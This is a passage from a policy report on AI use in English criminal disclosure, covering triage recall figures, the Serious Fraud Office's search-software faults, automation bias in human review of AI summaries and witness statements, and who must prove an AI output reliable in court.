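Some of this disagreement is reasonable, because people can differ over what a request covers. But it still means that a recall figure depends on whose judgment the researchers treat as correct. Investigators told Fisher that in criminal disclosure, too, two officers often look at the same material and reach entirely different conclusions.

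Redgrave's figures may not apply to a criminal case. They come from one set of documents about a heavily publicised subject, and Redgrave has kept the language model's instructions confidential. The expert found only 73 responsive documents, so the language model's true recall could plausibly be anywhere from 78% to 94%.

Responsive documents were also common in that collection, at about 7%, whereas only 0.1% of documents in the invented fraud case are disclosable. Redgrave's figures imply that the language model wrongly selected about 17% of the unresponsive documents. At that rate, officers in the fraud case would have to read roughly 690,000 irrelevant documents, which would take one person more than five years. A prosecutor facing that much reading would be tempted to use a stricter setting and accept lower recall. The 2009 tests show that good precision is possible when relevant documents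 are rare, but an agency would have to test its own tool on its own kind of case.

Evidence from other tasks is mixed. *Better Bill GPT* (Whitehouse, Lincoln and colleagues, 2025) compared language models with people at checking lines on lawyers' invoices. The best models scored 81% on a measure that combines precision and recall, against 43% for the best group of people. The researchers worked for Onit, which sells legal software. Deciding whether a charge breaks a billing rule is also a much narrower task than deciding whether a message might help a defendant.

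Language models have done less well at writing search terms. *Reassessing Large Language Model Boolean Query Generation for Systematic Reviews* (2025) tested them on medical reviews, in which researchers try to find every study on a question. The models' searches generally had higher precision than those written by people, but their recall was about 15% lower on average. In an earlier study the gap was 35% on one collection and 60% on another, so the models had improved a lot, and those available now are probably better still. But high precision with lower recall is more useful to a researcher who wants a few good papers than to a disclosure officer. An officer who used a model's search terms might see that nearly every document returned was relevant, without knowing what the search had missed.

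### Acceptance in civil cases

Lawyers in civil cases have used these tools for longer than police have. In the United States, each side must make a reasonable search for the documents its opponent requests. Bauer (2018), in the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology, writes that courts used to assume that manual review was accurate. They deferred to the lawyer's professional judgment unless the other side could show a deficiency. This assumption was much like the presumption that computers operate correctly, but it applied to human review.

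In 2012 Andrew Peck, a federal magistrate judge in New York, approved technology-assisted review (TAR) in Da Silva Moore v Publicis Groupe, a sex discrimination case. The Sedona Conference, a US legal research institute, calls his opinion seminal. Other judges followed, and by 2017 there were enough decisions for the institute to publish a guide to them. It updated the guide in 2023 as the *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition*.

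Civil courts in England and Wales are also flexible about technology. Eddison-Cook (2026) writes in *Paint by Numbers, Disclosure by Algorithm* that civil lawyers there have had more than a decade to develop agreed protocols and exercises for testing keywords. Parties can negotiate how to search and who bears the risk of a missed document.

These arrangements are a weaker precedent for criminal cases than they may seem. In a civil case, both sides often have documents to search and money to lose, so each has a reason to propose terms it could accept itself. A criminal defendant usually has no comparable search to offer in return, may depend on legal aid, and could go to prison if the prosecution's software misses something. Eddison-Cook makes the related point that the government is allocating the risk of AI errors on everyone's behalf.

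### The Serious Fraud Office's search faults

The SFO moved to AI-assisted review after testing it in its Rolls-Royce investigation. According to Legal Futures' *Bad news for barristers*, the software searched an estimated 30 million documents for any that might be legally privileged because they contained confidential legal advice or similar material. The SFO then bought the system, OpenText's Axcelerate. It has since confirmed to Shahid, a journalist writing in the Law Gazette, that it uses Axcelerate's technology-assisted review features to make disclosure more efficient.

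One setting in Autonomy Introspect, the older system used by the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), could affect many cases. Houssemayne du Boulay, a defence solicitor, learned of it while representing a former G4S executive whom the SFO was prosecuting for fraud. In 2022 the SFO told the defence that it had originally missed a key document supporting his client "because of the punctuation". The system indexed some punctuation marks as part of the word before them, so a search for "bribe" would not find the sentence "I have paid a bribe." According to Houssemayne du Boulay, the SFO had set the system up this way in 2009.

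He also says that some of the SFO's technical staff apparently knew about this but either did not tell the people writing the search terms or did not fully appreciate the consequences. The SFO had not mentioned the punctuation rule when it invited the defence to propose search terms, and the defence's searches failed in the same way. The SFO later offered no evidence against his client, which ended the case.

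The SFO describes the problem more mildly. In *Initial findings of our e-discovery review*, written for the SFO in February 2025, Wagstaff said the system had "specific rules" about how to construct search terms. He said the SFO had explained how the search worked in two court cases, but accepted that the issue could have caused it to miss disclosable material.

The SFO identified 66 past cases that had used Autonomy and ended in convictions. *Update on the Serious Fraud Office's e-discovery review* (Luxton, 2026) reports that by February 2026 the SFO had reviewed all but three and had found nothing that cast doubt on a conviction. That finding is reassuring only if the reviews would have found the missing documents. Houssemayne du Boulay told Shahid that in the reviews he knew about, the SFO had resisted rerunning the searches. The SFO replied that it had corrected the search terms where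 it had needed to repeat searches.

In late 2025 the SFO found another fault. Autonomy had failed to open some container files, such as zipped folders and email archives. Shahid reports that in the prosecution of three men over alleged bribery by the company London Mining, more than 40 unopened containers held about 600,000 items. The SFO dropped that case in February 2026. Luxton estimated that the fault might have affected about 20 cases and said the SFO had already cleared one of them.

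Wagstaff reports that Axcelerate also had a fault, an "encoding issue" that affected how some words appeared in documents that staff had loaded into the system. Fisher wrote that searches had missed some documents as a result, although the SFO told him that it had checked again and found nothing significant so far.

Most of these were ordinary faults in searching and opening files, and none required a language model. A language model can miss documents in the same way if staff give it the wrong instructions or never load half the files. Houssemayne du Boulay blames the people more than the software, since the punctuation rule did harm only because nobody told the people who needed to know about it. He wants the SFO to obtain the external accreditation that dozens of police forces and other agencies have for their forensic work. The SFO told Shahid that it was making progress towards this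 but could not finish until it moved offices.

### The changes to the Code of Practice

The Home Office agreed in July 2026 to two of Fisher's recommendations that would support wider use of triage. Recommendation 7 would change the Code of Practice in three places:

- A new section on reviewing material would say that investigators may use technology to find relevant items, and that they have no duty to review every item by hand.
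- The paragraphs on the disclosure officer would say the same about finding items that may meet the disclosure test.
- The paragraph on prosecutors would let technology help them when the officer passes on a large volume of such items.

The defence could still object to the method, but Fisher wanted it to do so as early as possible and to link the objection to its defence statement. This is a reasonable way to prevent delay, but a defendant who does not know that a document is missing would need some information about the search settings to object.

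Lawyers differ in emphasis over how much the amendment will change. Fisher thought that the courts and the Attorney General's Guidelines already accepted that nobody can read everything. Eddison-Cook agrees that the law is partly catching up with practice, but thinks it matters more that the prosecution will, for the first time, have official approval to identify material without any human review. These views are compatible, since the amendment may not alter what the SFO does in its largest cases but could encourage an ordinary police force to leave unread documents that it would previously have worried about not reading.

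The recommendation sets no minimum recall and no sample size. The Home Office expects its planned forum on disclosure technology to agree measures of accuracy. Until the forum does, an officer could use a tool whose recall nobody has measured and still comply with the amended Code.

Recommendation 9 would let officers use metadata schedules, which are automatic lists of details such as dates, senders and subject lines, alongside written descriptions and block listing. New guidance would set out when these schedules are a "proportionate and reliable" way to list unused material. Fisher described an SFO fraud case with about 8.5 million documents, in which the search terms alone produced more than 140,000 hits. He had also heard of trials in which the two sides agreed to put marginal items on a metadata schedule and write proper descriptions only for documents found with agreed search terms.

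Eddison-Cook suggests that these schedules may help the defence see what unused material exists. They would help less with triage errors, because officers schedule only the material they consider relevant. An email that software wrongly classed as irrelevant would appear on neither kind of schedule.

An agency could also produce a list of metadata for the documents its software had discarded. In the hypothetical fraud case, a defendant who remembered emailing his accountant on a certain day could then look for that email among the 3.9 million. The list would be easy to make, but it would reveal who had been in contact with whom, including people with no connection to the crime. A judge might reasonably limit it to certain dates or accounts.

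### Whether matching human review is enough

People usually defend these tools by arguing that they need only do as well as human reviewers. Bauer (2018) argued that it made little sense to hold technology-assisted review to a higher standard than exhaustive manual review, which research had shown to be inconsistent. If officers would find 70% of the disclosable documents in a case and software would find 80%, rejecting the software because it misses 20% would leave the defendant worse off.

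This is a strong argument against demanding perfection, and the Redgrave figures support it. But an agency that claims parity with human review has to measure it, and has to compare the tool with what would really happen in the case. No officer will read 4 million documents, so the realistic alternative is usually a keyword search followed by people reading the results. The agency should therefore know the recall of its keyword searches as well as that of its new tool.

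The argument is weaker when many cases share the same settings. Suppose 1,000 defendants each depend on one message, and officers working separately overlook 10% of these messages. About 100 defendants, more or less at random, lose the message they depend on. Now suppose a national tool also misses 10%, but because it fails to recognise the slang of one group of young people. The average is the same, but all 100 defendants come from that group, and the tool's recall for them is zero.

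A second check is also weaker when it shares settings with the first, because a tool that sorts or summarises the same documents twice tends to repeat its mistakes. The G4S defence team brought new search terms and a different view of the case, but its searches used the SFO's index and repeated the SFO's error.

On the other hand, a shared error is easier to trace and correct. The SFO could list the 66 convictions it needed to check because all of those cases had used the same system, whereas nobody could list every case in which a tired officer had skipped a message. But somebody has to notice the fault, and the agency has to have kept the documents, the settings and a record of each search. The SFO's punctuation rule was in place for about 13 years before the defence in the G4S case heard of it.

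Matching human reviewers is therefore a sensible minimum for a tool that one team uses in one case, but too low a standard for settings that every police force will share. A national tool should have to match people on each important kind of material, including slang, foreign languages and voice notes, as well as on average. The time spent testing a national tool is also easier to justify. Reading 29,200 discarded documents takes about 490 hours, which would be a heavy burden in a single prosecution but is very little for a tool that might sort the evidence in thousands of them.

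Each case would still need its own checks even with national tests, because a tool that works well in general can fail when an officer writes poor instructions or doesn't load all the files. Those checks should use a different method from the original search. If a language model sorted the documents, officers could run a keyword search over the ones it rejected. If officers used keywords to sort them, they could ask a language model to read a sample of the documents the search left out.

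## Human review of AI output and automation bias

Tests can show how often a tool makes mistakes, but police and prosecutors also rely on people to catch them in each case. When the Home Office announced its plan for AI summaries in July 2026, the interim director of PoliceAI spoke of "the professional judgement that technology can never replace". The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) gives a similar assurance about a language model that drafts its letters. According to IDM's *UK Crown Prosecutor pilots use of GenAI*, every draft goes through several layers of human review and approval. The value of these assurances depends on what reviewers are able to check and how much they check in practice.

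### What a reviewer needs

A person oversees an AI tool in a useful sense only if he can do four things:

- see the source from which the tool worked
- find the time to read it
- recognise an error when he reads one
- overrule the tool

Suppose an officer has to approve an AI summary of messages in an assault case. The summary says that the complainant arranged to meet a friend at the pub at eight, but omits that the complainant also planned to hit the defendant. If the officer has only the summary, he cannot discover the omission. If he can open the messages with one click but has 300 summaries to approve in an eight-hour shift, he has about a minute and a half for each and will open very few conversations. If he reads the messages but does not know that the defendant claims self-defence, he may not see why the plan matters. Even if he does see why, he may approve the summary if he has to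 explain to a supervisor why he is slower than his colleagues.

Thorne also distinguishes a reviewer who checks an output against the evidence from one who reads it and thinks it looks reasonable. The second does not provide the same safeguard. Asking the tool to explain its answer does not replace the check, because a language model may generate the explanation too, without any record of how it produced the answer.

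The four conditions get harder to meet as AI output moves from police to prosecutors and courts. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) identified 15 policing tasks that language models could be used for within five years, and 17 associated risks. Police would use the tools directly, while prosecutors and courts would be affected mainly through the documents they receive. In one example, a model adds something to a witness statement that makes a weak case look strong enough to charge. In another, a model adds something to a statement in a strong case, and the witness loses credibility when the defence exposes the addition. In both examples, the officer who interviewed the witness had the best chance of noticing the addition. The prosecutor sees a finished statement and has no particular reason to ask for the recording.

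### Two forms of automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine instead of checking for oneself. It takes two forms: accepting the machine's output, and assuming that nothing is wrong because the machine has not flagged a problem. Much of the early research on it concerned pilots and automated cockpit aids.

In the first form, a person follows a wrong prompt from the machine. For example, an officer reads in the software's output that the suspect sent a threat, and copies this into his report although the messages show that the suspect received it. In the second form, the machine gives no prompt and the person does nothing. The software flags 40 messages as relevant, and the officer reads only those and misses a threat in an unflagged message. The second form is more dangerous in disclosure because nothing draws the officer's attention to the message the software missed.

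Relying on a machine can be reasonable. Nobody should redo a calculator's long division by hand, and an officer who knows from good tests that a tool finds dates in emails better than he does is right to use its dates. Reliance becomes a bias when someone trusts the tool more than its record justifies, or ignores contrary evidence he already has.

Confirmation bias, unlike automation bias, is the tendency to look for, and more readily believe, evidence that fits what one already thinks. If a detective believes that a suspect is guilty and accepts without checking an AI summary of messages that makes him look guilty, either bias could explain it. One way to tell them apart would be to give the detective an equally unreliable summary that makes the suspect look innocent. Accepting that summary without checking suggests automation bias, while wanting to read the messages first suggests confirmation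 bias.

The two can also combine. The detective's theory shapes the instructions he gives the model, the model returns a summary that fits the theory, and the summary then looks to him like independent support for it.

### Fingerprint examiners and ranked lists

Some of the best evidence about expert reviewers in criminal justice comes from fingerprint examination. Software compares a print from a crime scene with tens of millions of prints in a database and returns a list of candidates, ranked by similarity. An examiner then works through the list and decides whether any candidate matches.

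In 2012 the psychologist Itiel Dror and his colleagues published an experiment in which 23 examiners received 3,680 of these lists as part of their normal casework. Each list had 15 candidates, which made 55,200 comparisons. The researchers had changed the order of the candidates, so the first print was not always the one the software had scored as most similar. The examiners still spent more time on whichever print came first and were more likely to call it a match, whether or not it was one.

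These examiners met most of the conditions for effective oversight. They were specialists, had both prints in front of them, and had the authority to reject every candidate, but the order of the list still influenced them. Having an expert check the source is necessary but does not remove the bias.

The experiment does not show how often a police officer would accept a bad summary. It involved only 23 people, and comparing two fingerprints is unlike reading a chat. The experiment's task is closer to triage, in which software ranks documents and people start at the top. A reviewer who knows that a document is ranked 9,000th has good reason to expect it to be irrelevant, and may be less likely to judge a borderline message relevant than if it were ranked ninth.

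People do not always defer to software. In the law firm Redgrave's comparison of document review tools, contract lawyers rejected about a third of the relevant documents they reviewed, many of which a classifier had suggested. Reviewers can introduce errors as well as miss them, so the number of changes they make is a poor measure of how well they check.

### The Hertfordshire trial

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*, studied ADA, a police tool whose reviewers knew the source material unusually well. Hertfordshire Constabulary tried it with victims of domestic abuse who spoke to an officer by video. ADA transcribed the conversation and drafted a witness statement in two or three minutes. The officer, who had just heard the whole account, corrected the draft, and the victim then read and signed it.

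The researchers interviewed three officers who had used ADA, as well as managers, other staff and the developer. They also compared AI and human versions of statements from four old cases and analysed another 18 statements from test transcripts. None of the samples came from a live case.

Some of the mistakes in the first version were easy to spot. ADA replaced swear words with asterisks, although a witness statement should repeat exactly what an offender said. It also inserted words nobody had said, including "Akhilesh Yadav", an Indian politician's name. Others took more effort to correct. The drafts jumbled the order of events and included everyone the victim had mentioned, such as a new partner with no connection to the offence. One draft used the word "insidious", which the officer knew the victim had not said. In complicated cases, ADA sometimes missed evidence on the points the prosecution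 would have to prove.

The interviewees disagreed about how reliable the human check would be. One officer said that a final statement should never misrepresent the witness, because both the officer and the witness read it. Another interviewee, who was further from the daily work, warned that "it becomes very easy to stop doing that human check" once people rely on the automation. The study cannot settle this disagreement, because its interviews, readability and style scores, and call-length data do not measure how many errors reviewers missed.

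Even a perfect comparison of the draft with the recording would not have revealed some omissions. One officer explained that writing a statement during the interview had helped show where to ask for more detail, but ADA produced its draft only after the interview had finished. If the officer never asked whether anyone else had seen the assault, the draft could match the recording perfectly and investigators could still miss a witness.

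Other officers thought their questions had improved. They no longer had to type while the victim was talking, and one said this left "more headspace" to decide what to ask next. An officer with dyslexia reported building better rapport and saving a lot of time. These accounts are compatible, since a tool may help an officer who struggles to take notes and hinder one who thinks by writing.

Everyone agreed that only experienced officers should use ADA, and one put the minimum at two years' service. This is sensible for current officers but hard to sustain, because recruits learn what a good statement contains by writing their own, poorly at first. If software writes the first draft from their third year onwards, they will have less practice than the people who now check it. Turnover made this worse in Hertfordshire, where officers joined the video team for three to six months and left just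 as they had learned how to get good results from the software.

Walley and Glasspoole-Bird concluded that the need for extra quality checks offset some of the productivity gains from the software. One officer found that repairing a disjointed statement about a complex case took longer than writing one from scratch.

### Axon's Draft One

The same evaluation describes a randomised trial of Draft One, a product from the US company Axon that drafts police reports from the audio of officers' body cameras. The software prompts officers to check details and insert information before they finish. Adams and colleagues ran the trial in 2024 and found no significant time savings. One reason may be that officers already used templates and stock phrases, so the software replaced text that had taken little effort to write. According to Axon's internal study, the reports had better terminology and were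 more coherent, with similar completeness and objectivity.

A supervisor may treat a muddled report as a sign of muddled work and ask questions about it. If software makes every report fluent, supervisors lose that sign. Adams and colleagues thought the uniform polish of AI reports might make them more credible to readers or make them seem less authentic.

The American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns against the use of AI for police reports, has raised a related objection. An officer who writes his own report must explain why he stopped and searched somebody, and knowing this may make him think harder before he acts. Editing a draft does not require him to construct that justification himself. The camera also records only part of what happened, and an officer who reads an account based on its audio before writing his own may forget to include things that only he saw.

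### Errors that reviewers missed or caught

In 2025, West Midlands Police used false information from Microsoft Copilot while preparing material about a proposed ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a match against Aston Villa that November. Thorne reports that Copilot had referred to disorder at an earlier match that never took place. Anyone could have found the mistake by checking a list of past fixtures. But the false information read like ordinary police intelligence, and there was no source document beside it to prompt a comparison.

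Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes how two prosecutors missed a false legal authority in the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) case against a boy for something he allegedly did at age 11. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case, and the written record of her decision referred three times to a nonexistent Court of Appeal decision. Six days later, the Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed her decision. The boy's lawyers found the error after the CPS disclosed the record on 7 October. The High Court called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the mistake had not changed the outcome. The Guardian understands that the false citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

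A second signature did not help in that case, perhaps because a manager who confirms a decision normally considers whether the reasoning is coherent and assumes that the person who wrote it has looked up the authorities. The boy's lawyers, by contrast, wanted to show that the decision was wrong, so they had a reason to look up every case it cited.

The CPS had already faced similar criticism over Tobosaru v Court of Law Craiova, an extradition case involving two Romanians. According to Irwin Mitchell's *AI Reliance, CPS practice and public law risk* (2026), the CPS had submitted authorities that did not exist, and the proceedings raised concerns that people had not questioned AI-assisted material closely enough. The High Court still upheld the extradition orders.

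In R v Gibson, a police officer asked Copilot for a victim's statement that would make a judge weep. Dolan and Hill report that the sentencing judge seems to have recognised the statement as rhetoric. He relied on only two facts in it, that the offender had worn a balaclava and that the victim had feared he meant to kill her. She had given both in her interview. The Court of Appeal called the officer's conduct "deplorable" but rejected this ground of appeal because the statement had not increased the sentence.

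The judge had presumably read many victims' statements, and this one did not sound like a victim. Disclosure officers will usually lack that advantage, because a bland summary of a phone conversation sounds the same whether or not it leaves out a threat.

Human review also fails when the reviewer wants the wrong output. Thorne reports that a Derbyshire detective is under criminal investigation for allegedly telling a chatbot to produce case paperwork in ways meant to influence charging decisions, and that several rape convictions are under review. TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026) reports that the police watchdog is also investigating alleged gross misconduct. As of August, no one had been charged. If the allegations are true, requiring the user to approve the output would not have prevented the misconduct.

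These cases cannot show how often reviewers fail. Most involve inventions that are easy to disprove, such as an invented legal case or football match, and each document reached somebody outside the team that produced it. When a summary leaves out a message, the omission is usually harder to detect, and the summary usually stays within the team.

Outside review can also come too late. In the Ohio face-match case that Lawal and colleagues describe, the judge rejected the match as grounds for a search, but the police had already searched the man's home.

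### What a partial check can find

Suppose software has summarised 2,000 conversations from the phones in a case, and ten of the summaries leave out a fact that the defence should have. A reviewer who reads only the summaries, however carefully, will find none of the ten, because he can't see what was left out.

If he picks 5% of the conversations at random and compares each with its summary, he has a 95% chance of missing any particular omission. The chance that he misses all ten is about 0.95^10, or 60%, so he has about a 40% chance of finding at least one. The figures in the table are based on the assumptions that each comparison takes six minutes and that he recognises every omission in the summaries he checks.

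| Share of conversations checked | Time needed | Chance of finding at least one | Average number found | Chance of finding all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 10 hours | 40% | 0.5 | Almost 0 |
| 26% | 52 hours | 95% | 2.6 | Almost 0 |
| 50% | 100 hours | 99.9% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 180 hours | Almost 100% | 9 | 35% |
| All | 200 hours | 100% | 10 | 100% |

A partial check is a reasonable way to detect that something is wrong, but it leaves many errors uncorrected. A reviewer who checks half of the conversations will still miss about five errors, which may concern five different defendants or all concern one. The check is useful mainly if finding the first error leads to a wider search. An agency should decide the scope of that search in advance, because otherwise the reviewer will be tempted to correct the one faulty summary he found and move on.

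If the reviewer recognizes only 70% of the omissions in the material he checks, his chance of finding at least one with a 5% check falls from 40% to about 30%.

AI software can still save time when an officer checks all of its output. Suppose an officer working by hand needs five minutes to read a conversation and three to describe it, or about 267 hours for all 2,000. With an AI draft, he still spends five minutes reading each conversation but only one comparing it with the draft, which brings the total to 200 hours. The force saves a quarter of the time, and a person still reads every message. If the officer instead approves each summary on sight in half a minute, he finishes in about 17 hours, which is closer to what a force that has promised large savings will want.

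Better software may not fix this, because people check less when they rarely find errors. Suppose, hypothetically, that a tool makes a serious error in 10% of its summaries. Officers learn to distrust it and catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of the final summaries are wrong. The supplier then cuts the error rate to 3%. Officers now see mostly good summaries, stop opening most of the sources and catch only 30% of the errors, so 2.1% of the final summaries are wrong. In practice, an improvement in software could easily outweigh the loss of attention, so a force should measure the tool and its reviewers together.

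### What official procedures ask of reviewers

The Home Office describes the existing Joint Operating Procedure as a standardised approach to how police and prosecutors work together when they use AI. The wider protocol that Fisher recommended will cover:

- **Principles:** "appropriate human oversight", clear accountability, legality, proportionality and safeguards for a fair trial.
- **Testing and records:** enough of both for somebody to audit a tool, with attention to accuracy, security, bias and whether people can explain the output.
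- **Training:** guidance and learning so that staff can use the tools competently and within the law.

Police, prosecutors, defence lawyers and judges will all help to write it, and the Home Office has promised regular reviews.

The meaning of "appropriate" is crucial because an officer who opens every conversation and one who clicks "approve" 2,000 times both provide some human oversight. The Home Office has said that technology should aid "thinking" disclosure, not replace legal duties or professional judgment. That rules out leaving the decision to software, but it does not specify how many sources an officer should open, or whether he may certify a schedule after checking only that its entries make sense. The planned change to the Code of Practice will confirm that he need not review every item by hand. Unless the protocol specifies what he must review, the two documents could leave him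 free to check nothing against the source.

The government has also agreed to a shared learning standard for investigators and disclosure officers, which will include the use of technology to manage material. Fisher wanted agencies to record and report who had completed the training. Those records would be useful, but they would not show whether the people trained can spot a missing threat.

This summer's pause on AI-written court statements is a blunter control. Alex Murray, the head of PoliceAI, wants forces to assess such systems properly before they use them. Thorne notes that PoliceAI is itself developing tools to prepare case files and check their quality. Stopping officers from using untested commercial chatbots is consistent with testing something better. But if software both drafts a file and checks its quality, the officer who signs it will have even less reason to open the sources.

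### Whether a promise of review can do harm

There is a serious argument that requiring a person to check AI output can make things worse, because it makes a flawed tool easier to adopt.

Suppose a police force is considering a summary tool that leaves out too much. Without human review, the force would have to show that the tool was good enough by itself, which it could not do. With human review, it can admit that the tool makes mistakes and say that an officer will catch them. The force then buys the tool, although nobody has found out how many mistakes officers catch. When a missed mistake later harms a defendant, attention turns to the officer who approved the summary. He was formally responsible for it, but he did not choose the tool, set its instructions or decide that he should check 300 summaries in a shift. The people who made those choices can say they required human oversight.

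The first reply to this argument is that people do catch mistakes. Hertfordshire's officers removed words that victims had not said, and the judge in Gibson ignored the rhetoric. Without human review, those errors would have remained. This is true, but it does not answer the argument, which concerns tools that agencies would not have adopted without the promise of review.

Thorne argues that verification, besides catching errors, keeps responsibility with someone who can explain where the evidence came from and why a court should trust it. But an officer who approved an AI summary without opening the source can explain very little of this.

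Officials can also point out that they do not propose to rely on reviewers alone. The Home Office has promised to validate schedule-writing tools in real working conditions before any wider use. These pilots will provide evidence on whether review works if they test the tool together with the officers who will check it, at the pace they will work in practice. The argument against relying on review will still apply in full if the pilots test only the software and assume that the officers are careful.

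The argument is therefore a good reason not to accept human review as a defence of a weak tool when nobody has measured how well the review works, but it is not a reason to remove the review. An agency that wants to rely on its reviewers should have to show how often the software makes errors and what share of those errors the reviewers catch.

### Ways to improve checking

To hide the cue that misled people in the fingerprint experiment, some examiners have proposed removing the software's scores and shuffling the candidates before anyone compares them. A disclosure team cannot shuffle 4 million documents, because the work would be impossible without the ranking. But it could shuffle the documents that the software selected for reading and mix in some that it rejected, without telling the reviewers which are which, so that they have to judge each document by its contents.

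Independent opinions also help. Research on fingerprint examiners has found that combining the decisions of small groups who work separately can substantially improve on individual performance. If two reviewers each catch half of the errors, and their misses are unrelated, together they will catch 75%. But if each relaxes because he knows about the other, and catches only 30%, the pair will catch 51%, hardly more than one careful reviewer. The gain may be smaller still when the second reviewer merely confirms what the first has signed, as a manager normally does. Most forces could not afford two independent readings of everything, so a second reading makes most sense for a sample or for the material closest to the issues in dispute.

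Software could also link each sentence of a summary to the messages behind it, which would let a reviewer catch an invented or distorted claim in seconds. These links would not reveal omissions, because a missing sentence has no link. The officers in Hertfordshire asked for a more useful feature, which would let them choose an offence and see the supporting part of the transcript beside each point that the prosecution would have to prove, with a blank where there was no support. A disclosure tool could do the same for the defence, with headings such as self-defence, alibi and mistaken identity. An officer who saw nothing under "self-defence" in a case about a fight would at least know to check the source for evidence of it.

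Planting errors is the most direct way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. A police force could take summaries from finished cases, remove a known fact from 40 of them, and mix these with sound ones in a training exercise that looks like ordinary work. If an officer catches 30 of the 40, his true detection rate is probably between 60% and 86%. The force could repeat the exercise after a few months to see whether familiarity with the tool has made him less careful. It should not plant errors in a live case, where one might reach the defence or the jury.

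Ordinary records would show much of this without any exercise. The software can log whether a reviewer opened the source, how long it stayed open and what he changed. A log cannot prove that he understood what he read, and an officer who knows about it can leave a conversation open without reading it. But if the log shows that he approved 2,000 summaries in an afternoon without opening any of the messages, that is enough to show that his review was inadequate.

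## Who must prove that an AI output is reliable or unreliable

Suppose a police log shows that an officer approved 2,000 AI summaries in an afternoon without opening any messages. A defence lawyer would want to see that log, but the police hold it and the lawyer may not know it exists. The lawyer's options depend on which side must prove that the summaries are reliable or unreliable, and on what the prosecution must disclose without being asked.

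### What each side has to show

With few exceptions, the prosecution has the legal burden of proof in a criminal trial. In theory, the presumption that a computer was working correctly does not change this, because it places only an evidential burden on the defendant. Once the defendant has produced enough evidence to raise a real question about whether the computer was working correctly, the prosecution must prove that it was.

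Critics often describe the rule as harsher than this. Lawal and colleagues write that a system is "assumed to be right, unless the defendant can prove otherwise", and they treat the presumption as a reverse burden, a rule that makes a defendant prove a fact or lose on it. *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers*, a journalist's article from Post Office Scandal, reports the milder view that the presumption reverses the burden in effect. The journalist knew of no case involving a sub-postmaster in which anyone had quoted the presumption.

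Whether a defendant has an evidential or a legal burden could decide a case. Suppose the only evidence against a man accused of burglary is a face match, and the jurors think there is a 30% chance that the software was not working properly. If he has only an evidential burden, they should not convict him, because they cannot be sure that the software was working. If he had the legal burden, he would have to persuade them that a fault was more likely than not. A 30% chance would not be enough, so they would have to assume that the software had worked.

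Lawal and colleagues therefore overstate the law, though they may be describing what happens in some courtrooms. A judge who requires the defence to identify a particular fault before it can question a program is asking for something close to proof.

The presumption can also help a defendant. *Disclosure in the Digital Age* (2025), Fisher's report for the Independent Review of Disclosure and Fraud Offences, notes that defence firms have started using AI to review material too.

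| Question | Who has to show what |
|---|---|
| Did the defendant commit the offence? | The prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt |
| Was the software behind a prosecution exhibit working? | The court presumes so. If the defence raises a real doubt, the prosecution must prove it beyond reasonable doubt |
| Was the software behind a defence exhibit working? | The court presumes so. If the prosecution raises a real doubt, the defence must prove it on the balance of probabilities |
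| Should the prosecution hand over a record? | The prosecution must do so if the record meets the disclosure test. A defendant who wants a judge to order it must give reasons |
| Did the software that sorted or summarised the unused material work? | No rule of evidence requires either side to show anything |

Most of the police uses of AI ministers have planned belong in the bottom row. A defendant who suspects a bad search has no burden of proof, but the prosecution doesn't have to defend the software either. The defendant has to ask for records, and the disclosure rules determine whether he gets them.

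### The circularity argument

In a House of Lords debate in March 2026, Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, asked how a person could "assert their case without having proper access to the system" that had produced the evidence (Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026)). Her question reflects an argument that goes in a circle:

1. To challenge an AI output, a defendant needs some reason to think it is wrong.
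2. The reasons are in the software's logs, instructions, settings and error records.
3. The prosecution holds these records.
4. To obtain them, the defendant needs some reason to think the output is wrong.

If all four statements are true, a defendant can never begin.

Defenders of the present law reply that a defendant needs hardly any reason to rebut the presumption that a computer is reliable, but Mason says that defendants have found this threshold impossible to meet in practice.

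It is not clear what evidence would be enough to challenge the reliability of a language model's output. A court would probably dismiss a general complaint that language models make mistakes, because any defendant could say the same of any AI output. A measured error rate for the version the police used should be enough. If tests show that a tool omits an important fact from 2% of its summaries, each summary has roughly a 2% chance of such an omission, unless it was easier or harder to write than the ones tested. A proven mistake in another summary from the same case should also be enough. But the defence can use such evidence only if somebody has measured and published an error rate, or if the defence has found a mistake in another summary.

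A defendant can sometimes show that an output is wrong without the software's records. If the prosecution has disclosed a conversation along with its AI summary, the defendant's lawyer can compare the two and point to a threat the summary left out, without knowing why the software omitted it. The defendant may also remember a message that is missing from the summary. Neither method works for a conversation on someone else's phone that the software discarded and nobody disclosed.

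The prosecution may not hold the records either. If a police force sends documents to a language model on a company's computers, the company may have the only full log and may delete it after a few weeks. A defendant who asks for the log under section 8 of the 1996 Act must show reasonable cause to believe that the prosecutor has it, and the prosecutor may truthfully reply that he does not have it. A force can prevent this by requiring the company to hand over the logs, or by saving its own copies as it goes along.

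The weakest part of the argument is the claim that the defence cannot get records without grounds. The prosecutor must disclose anything that meets the disclosure test, even if the defence doesn't ask for it, and that may include a known fault in a search tool. But the prosecutor may not recognise a fault. For example, an instruction to summarise the suspect's threats looks normal until someone asks whether the complainant made threats too.

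Under section 8, a defendant who has served a defence statement must describe the material he wants and explain why it meets the disclosure test, but he does not have to prove a fault. Explaining is harder than describing. In a case about a fight, for example, a search log does not show who threw the first punch. The defendant would have to argue that the log might show that nobody had searched for threats by the complainant, and that such threats would support self-defence. Judges might disagree about whether this argument is speculation.

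The judge may also be reluctant to read the material to decide whether it meets the test. Fisher cites R v B, a case from 2000, which suggests that doing so is inappropriate, although the court was applying an earlier version of the test.

Judges have another way to help. The Criminal Procedure Rules require them to manage cases actively, so a judge can ask at an early hearing how the prosecution searched a phone, without waiting for the defence to allege a fault. This would break the circle. It depends on somebody raising the matter early, and Fisher wants judges to be stricter about section 8 applications that come late. He recommended that they consider five things:

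- whether a fair trial requires the material
- whether disclosing it would breach data protection law
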